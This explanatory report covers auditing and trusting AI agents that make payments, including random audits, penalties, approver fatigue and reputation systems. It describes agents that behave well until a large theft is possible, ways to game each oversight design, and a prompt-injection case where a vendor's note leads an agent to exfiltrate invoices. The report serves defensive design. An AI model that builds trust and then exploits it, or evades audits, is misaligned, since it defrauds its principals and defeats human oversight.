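So far, the rule has treated harm as an accident that happens at a steady rate. This is wrong for an agent that behaves well until a payment is large enough to steal. If there is a 2.7% chance that the agent is planning this, a check on the $40,000 payment is worth up to $972.

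A thief can also exploit a predictable rule. If a check costs $2 and the bank relies on the 0.03% rate, it will check only payments above about $7,400. A thief who works this out can send six payments of $7,000 without being checked. The bank can respond by limiting the running total or checking some smaller payments at random.

### Random audits and the size of the penalty

Suppose the bank audits each payment with probability q, and an audit always exposes cheating. A cheat who escapes the audit gains G. A cheat who doesn't escape gains nothing and pays a penalty P. Cheating doesn't pay if

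qP > (1 − q)G

If the bank audits one payment in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain, so more than $180 for a $20 theft and more than $360,000 for a $40,000 one. At $2 per audit, auditing costs an average of 20 cents per payment. If audits catch only some of the cheating, the audit rate q has to be multiplied by the share they catch.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a general version of this problem, in which an authority announces how often it will check each kind of claim and applicants then decide whether to lie. It proves that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the authority worse off. One of its examples is China, which fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times the illicit turnover. In this model, an audit rate just over 20% deters cheating of any size at the lower fine, and just over 10% is enough at the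 higher one. Its other example is Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the maximum fee, catching one evader in twenty is enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll, but the same fee would barely deter someone who stood to gain $40,000.

The bank has the same problem if it can seize only a fixed bond. With a $10,000 bond, it has to audit about 0.2% of $20 payments, 9% of $1,000 payments and 80% of $40,000 payments.

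Simulations in *AME* (2026), a proposal for rewarding contributors to generative AI, also suggest that rare audits can work if participants put up large stakes. When they staked seven times their reward, auditing 10% of cases was enough, with a probability above 99.9%.

But penalties can be too high. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulates auditors who lose money when their vote differs from their committee's final verdict. The penalty has to be large enough to deter careless or bribed votes, but a very large one makes honest auditors avoid difficult cases. Honest operators can also be penalized by mistake. If 10% of payments are audited and one audit in 1,000 wrongly condemns a payment, a $360,000 penalty costs an honest operator an average of $36 per payment.

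The penalty for an agent's misconduct must fall on someone who can influence the agent's behavior and has enough to lose, usually the operator. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that AI agents respond less than people do to financial, legal and reputational consequences, although the person behind an agent may be liable for what it does.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a design for checking the output of AI models in which the operator bears the penalty. Randomly selected computers repeat some of the operator's computations. These light audits carry no penalty, but anyone who suspects cheating can bring a formal challenge before a committee. If the committee finds that the output was wrong, the operator loses its bond to the challengers and verifiers.

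An operator can't lose more than it has. If the software company has only $50,000, a $360,000 penalty can take only $50,000 from it, so the bank has to audit at least 44% of $40,000 payments instead of 10%.

### People who approve almost everything

Many systems rely on a person to check an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

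In a more informative experiment, researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own money. But if the finance manager did no better than the testers, reviewing every payment would deter theft only as well as a perfect audit of one payment in seven. A review of the $40,000 payment would be worth $1.63 instead of $10.80.

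Approvers make better decisions when they can see what an action will lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv" and ask to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

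The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about requests like this, half of them harmful.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

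Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance.

We can use the cost rule to compare the first and last rows. If a manager's time costs $60 an hour, the better display costs an extra 28 cents per decision. On the $40,000 payment, with a harm rate of 0.03%, it prevents an extra $3.70 in expected losses. But the manager also refuses about six more good payments in every hundred. If each wrong refusal costs more than about $59, the short description is the better choice. With either display, managers would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests than the study's volunteers did, because a manager who sees one harmful request in 3,000 is unlikely to stay as alert as a volunteer who sees one in two.

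Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules in advance helps people stop an agent from exceeding their requests. The 113 participants had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

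The group with rules stopped a smaller share of the overreach than either of the other groups, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed most decisions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' file operations going wrong and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

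Tired approvers also distort an agent's track record. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, so their repeated approvals may reflect fatigue more than trust. If the finance manager approved the purchasing agent's payments this way, 10,000 approvals would be much weaker evidence than 10,000 payments that somebody had checked against purchase orders.

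It makes sense to leave routine comparisons to software and save people's attention for the few decisions that need judgement. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend letting low-risk work proceed without interruption and asking the overseer for a justification in uncertain or unexpected cases.

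### What reputation does better

A check can help the bank decide about a payment that an agent has requested, but the manufacturer has to choose an agent before there is any payment to check. Suppose one agent loses the money in 1% of $20 payments and another in 0.1%. Over 10,000 payments, choosing the better agent saves $1,800, and the manufacturer can identify that agent from a reliable track record at almost no cost. The track record also supplies the probability of harm in the cost rule, which the bank needs to decide how much to spend on checks.

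Reputation can cover qualities that are hard to put into rules. A good purchasing agent notices when an order looks odd, asks a sensible question and explains its choices clearly. Customers see these qualities, though no signature proves them. Cairn, the rating service that Chard and colleagues built, lets raters score accuracy, speed, cost, reliability and safety separately and explain their scores in writing.

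A reputation system can also combine scattered receipts into a judgement. A customer can learn little about a supplier from one late delivery, but a hundred customers' receipts might show that the supplier is late every December. Chard and colleagues argue that no agent can establish this kind of knowledge alone.

In simulations, Cairn detected 95% of the agents that gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones. This makes it useful for spotting a data source that has become unreliable. It wouldn't protect the bank from an agent that needs to misbehave only once, because Cairn can react only after the misbehavior begins. It also failed abruptly when honest raters were no longer in the majority.

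Popularity is a poor substitute for this kind of record. On Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, agents' karma points had almost no correlation (0.02) with a language model's ratings of their comments.

Chard and colleagues also tested whether Cairn could recommend a suitable tool from a description of a task. The tool an agent had used was among the top five of 218 in 65% of searches, but in only 34% when that tool had mostly bad reviews. Searches therefore often fail to show the warnings users need most, so the absence of a bad review is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

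Random audits can make a track record much more reliable because they can catch bad payments that no customer would have disputed. If the bank thoroughly audits 1,000 randomly chosen payments and finds no problem, the 3/n limit puts the rate of bad payments at no more than 0.3%.

### Designs that combine scores with checks

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping separate records for each kind of work and including how strictly each result was checked. Tomašev and colleagues propose *graduated authority*, under which agents with little standing have spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with good reputations work with minimal intervention. *AgentValve* limits payments according to how much trust participants have extended to each other. Kroehl describes MolTrust, which combines trust scores with signed limits on each action, and proposes *recomputable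 trust*, which would let outsiders check by recalculation whether a marketplace had followed its own admission rules.

| Design | What the score decides | What is still checked | Evaluation | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chishti and colleagues | Who gets a task, with what access and stake | Each result, more strictly if the agent is doubtful | An invented example | Learn the standard tests or collude with a verifier |
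| Tomašev and colleagues | Spending caps and the amount of oversight | Permission for each high-stakes task, and its result | None | Take only easy tasks |
| *AgentValve* | The largest payment allowed | Whether enough unused trust is available | Prototype and simulated attacks | Earn trust with small sales, then steal |
| Kroehl | Which agents are acceptable partners | The signed limits on each action | Live since March 2026 with dozens of agents, untested under attack | Make false endorsers look independent |

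Keeping separate records for each type of task is a good defence against an agent that takes only easy tasks. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but its ten security tasks were checked only by automated scanners. Another has done only 50 debugging tasks, but experts reviewed its 30 security audits and judged 85% of them successful. A single overall score would favour the first agent, even though the second has stronger evidence of skill in security audits. The client should still have the second agent's work checked, since a 15% failure rate is high when $10 million is at risk.

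The method depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the purchasing agent has one record for all payments, paying 10,000 postage bills will still count as evidence that it can be trusted with a $40,000 transfer.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design with four levels of authority, based on a score from 0 to 100. A new agent can only read data. At the second level it can also write data, but a person must approve high-risk actions. At the highest level it has full access, and people review its actions only afterwards. Promotion requires a consistently good score over the last 50 actions, while a serious safety problem leads to immediate demotion. Software outside the agent enforces the permissions. The design also uses hidden test cases to check for misconduct.

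AWS reports no evaluation of the design. A clean record of 50 actions is too short to justify trusting an agent with a $40,000 payment, and the purchasing agent, which makes about 14 payments a day, would build that record in under four days. The design also removes advance approval at the highest level, so a thief could behave well until reaching that level and then steal without needing approval first. The bank could avoid this by letting a good score reduce the checks on small, reversible actions while keeping the checks on large payments for every agent.

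*AgentValve* limits losses without trying to identify thieves. If Ann trusts Ben for $100 and Ben trusts Carl for $60, Ann can pay Carl up to $60 through this chain. The system reserves the trust she uses until she reports on the result. A good report frees the reserved trust and lets Ann trust Carl directly for the amount she paid. A bad report permanently removes the trust she used from every link in the chain.

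False identities don't help Carl, because together they can use only the trust that honest participants have extended to his group. In tests with 10,000 false identities, the maximum loss stayed the same, whereas simple scores based on everyone's ratings would have allowed a loss 10,000 times as large. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

The drawback of this protection is that the system can reject many payments. In a network of 1,055 participants based on real Ethereum transfers, it approved only half of the test payments even under its loosest limits, mainly because there wasn't enough trust between the parties. It approved a much larger share in larger and denser simulated networks.

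The limit also covers only losses at any one moment, and honest sales raise it. A seller who satisfies the same buyer with 2,000 sales of $20 can gain $40,000 of direct trust and then steal that amount in a single transaction. If the buyer doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline for reporting it, the trust becomes available again and the seller can use it to steal again.

Recomputable trust addresses dishonesty by whoever applies the rules. Kroehl proposes five conditions that anyone could check from published data. In the planned full version, at least 101 qualified participants from at least four independent groups must rely on the rules. No participant may have more than 10% of the voting weight, and no group more than 33%. A 31-day waiting period must also pass without a valid veto. The system treats participants as one group if their endorsements come from largely the same sources,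 so an attacker would try to keep the overlap too low to trigger this grouping.

Recalculation can expose a marketplace that quietly breaks its own rules, but if the published ratings are fake, everyone who recalculates will get the same wrong result. The shared version of the scheme isn't yet in force, and one company runs the registry that supplies the existing trust scores.

### Do these repairs bring back authorities and favour incumbents?

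Supporters of open agent markets hoped to avoid central authorities, but these repairs reintroduce several. *AgentValve* starts with a few participants everyone must assume are honest. Chishti and colleagues need trustworthy verifiers, and any system of penalties needs someone to decide who cheated.

The repairs also make it harder for newcomers to compete. Suppose a check costs $2, and the bank checks every $20 payment by a new agent but only one in ten by an established one. Checks then cost the new agent's customers 10% of what they pay out, while the established agent's customers lose only 1%. Entry fees and larger stakes add to the disadvantage. Chishti and colleagues suggest starting new agents on demonstration tasks or in isolated test environments, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to balance protecting clients with giving newcomers a fair chance.

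The objection is strong against anyone who promises an anonymous market without trusted parties. It matters less to the bank, which already depends on courts, company registers and its own identity checks. Being able to inspect an authority's decisions and switch to another if necessary matters more to the bank.

Evidence about individual actions can help newcomers, because a grant for a single invoice protects the payment equally well on an agent's first day and after 10,000 payments. A market that relied only on track records would have to exclude the new agent.

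Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, because users with little money may choose agents that skip expensive checks. They propose compulsory minimum checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. How much such a rule would burden small operators depends on what the check costs. An automatic comparison for a fraction of a cent would hardly affect them, but a compulsory $2 review would cost a tenth of the value of a $20 payment.
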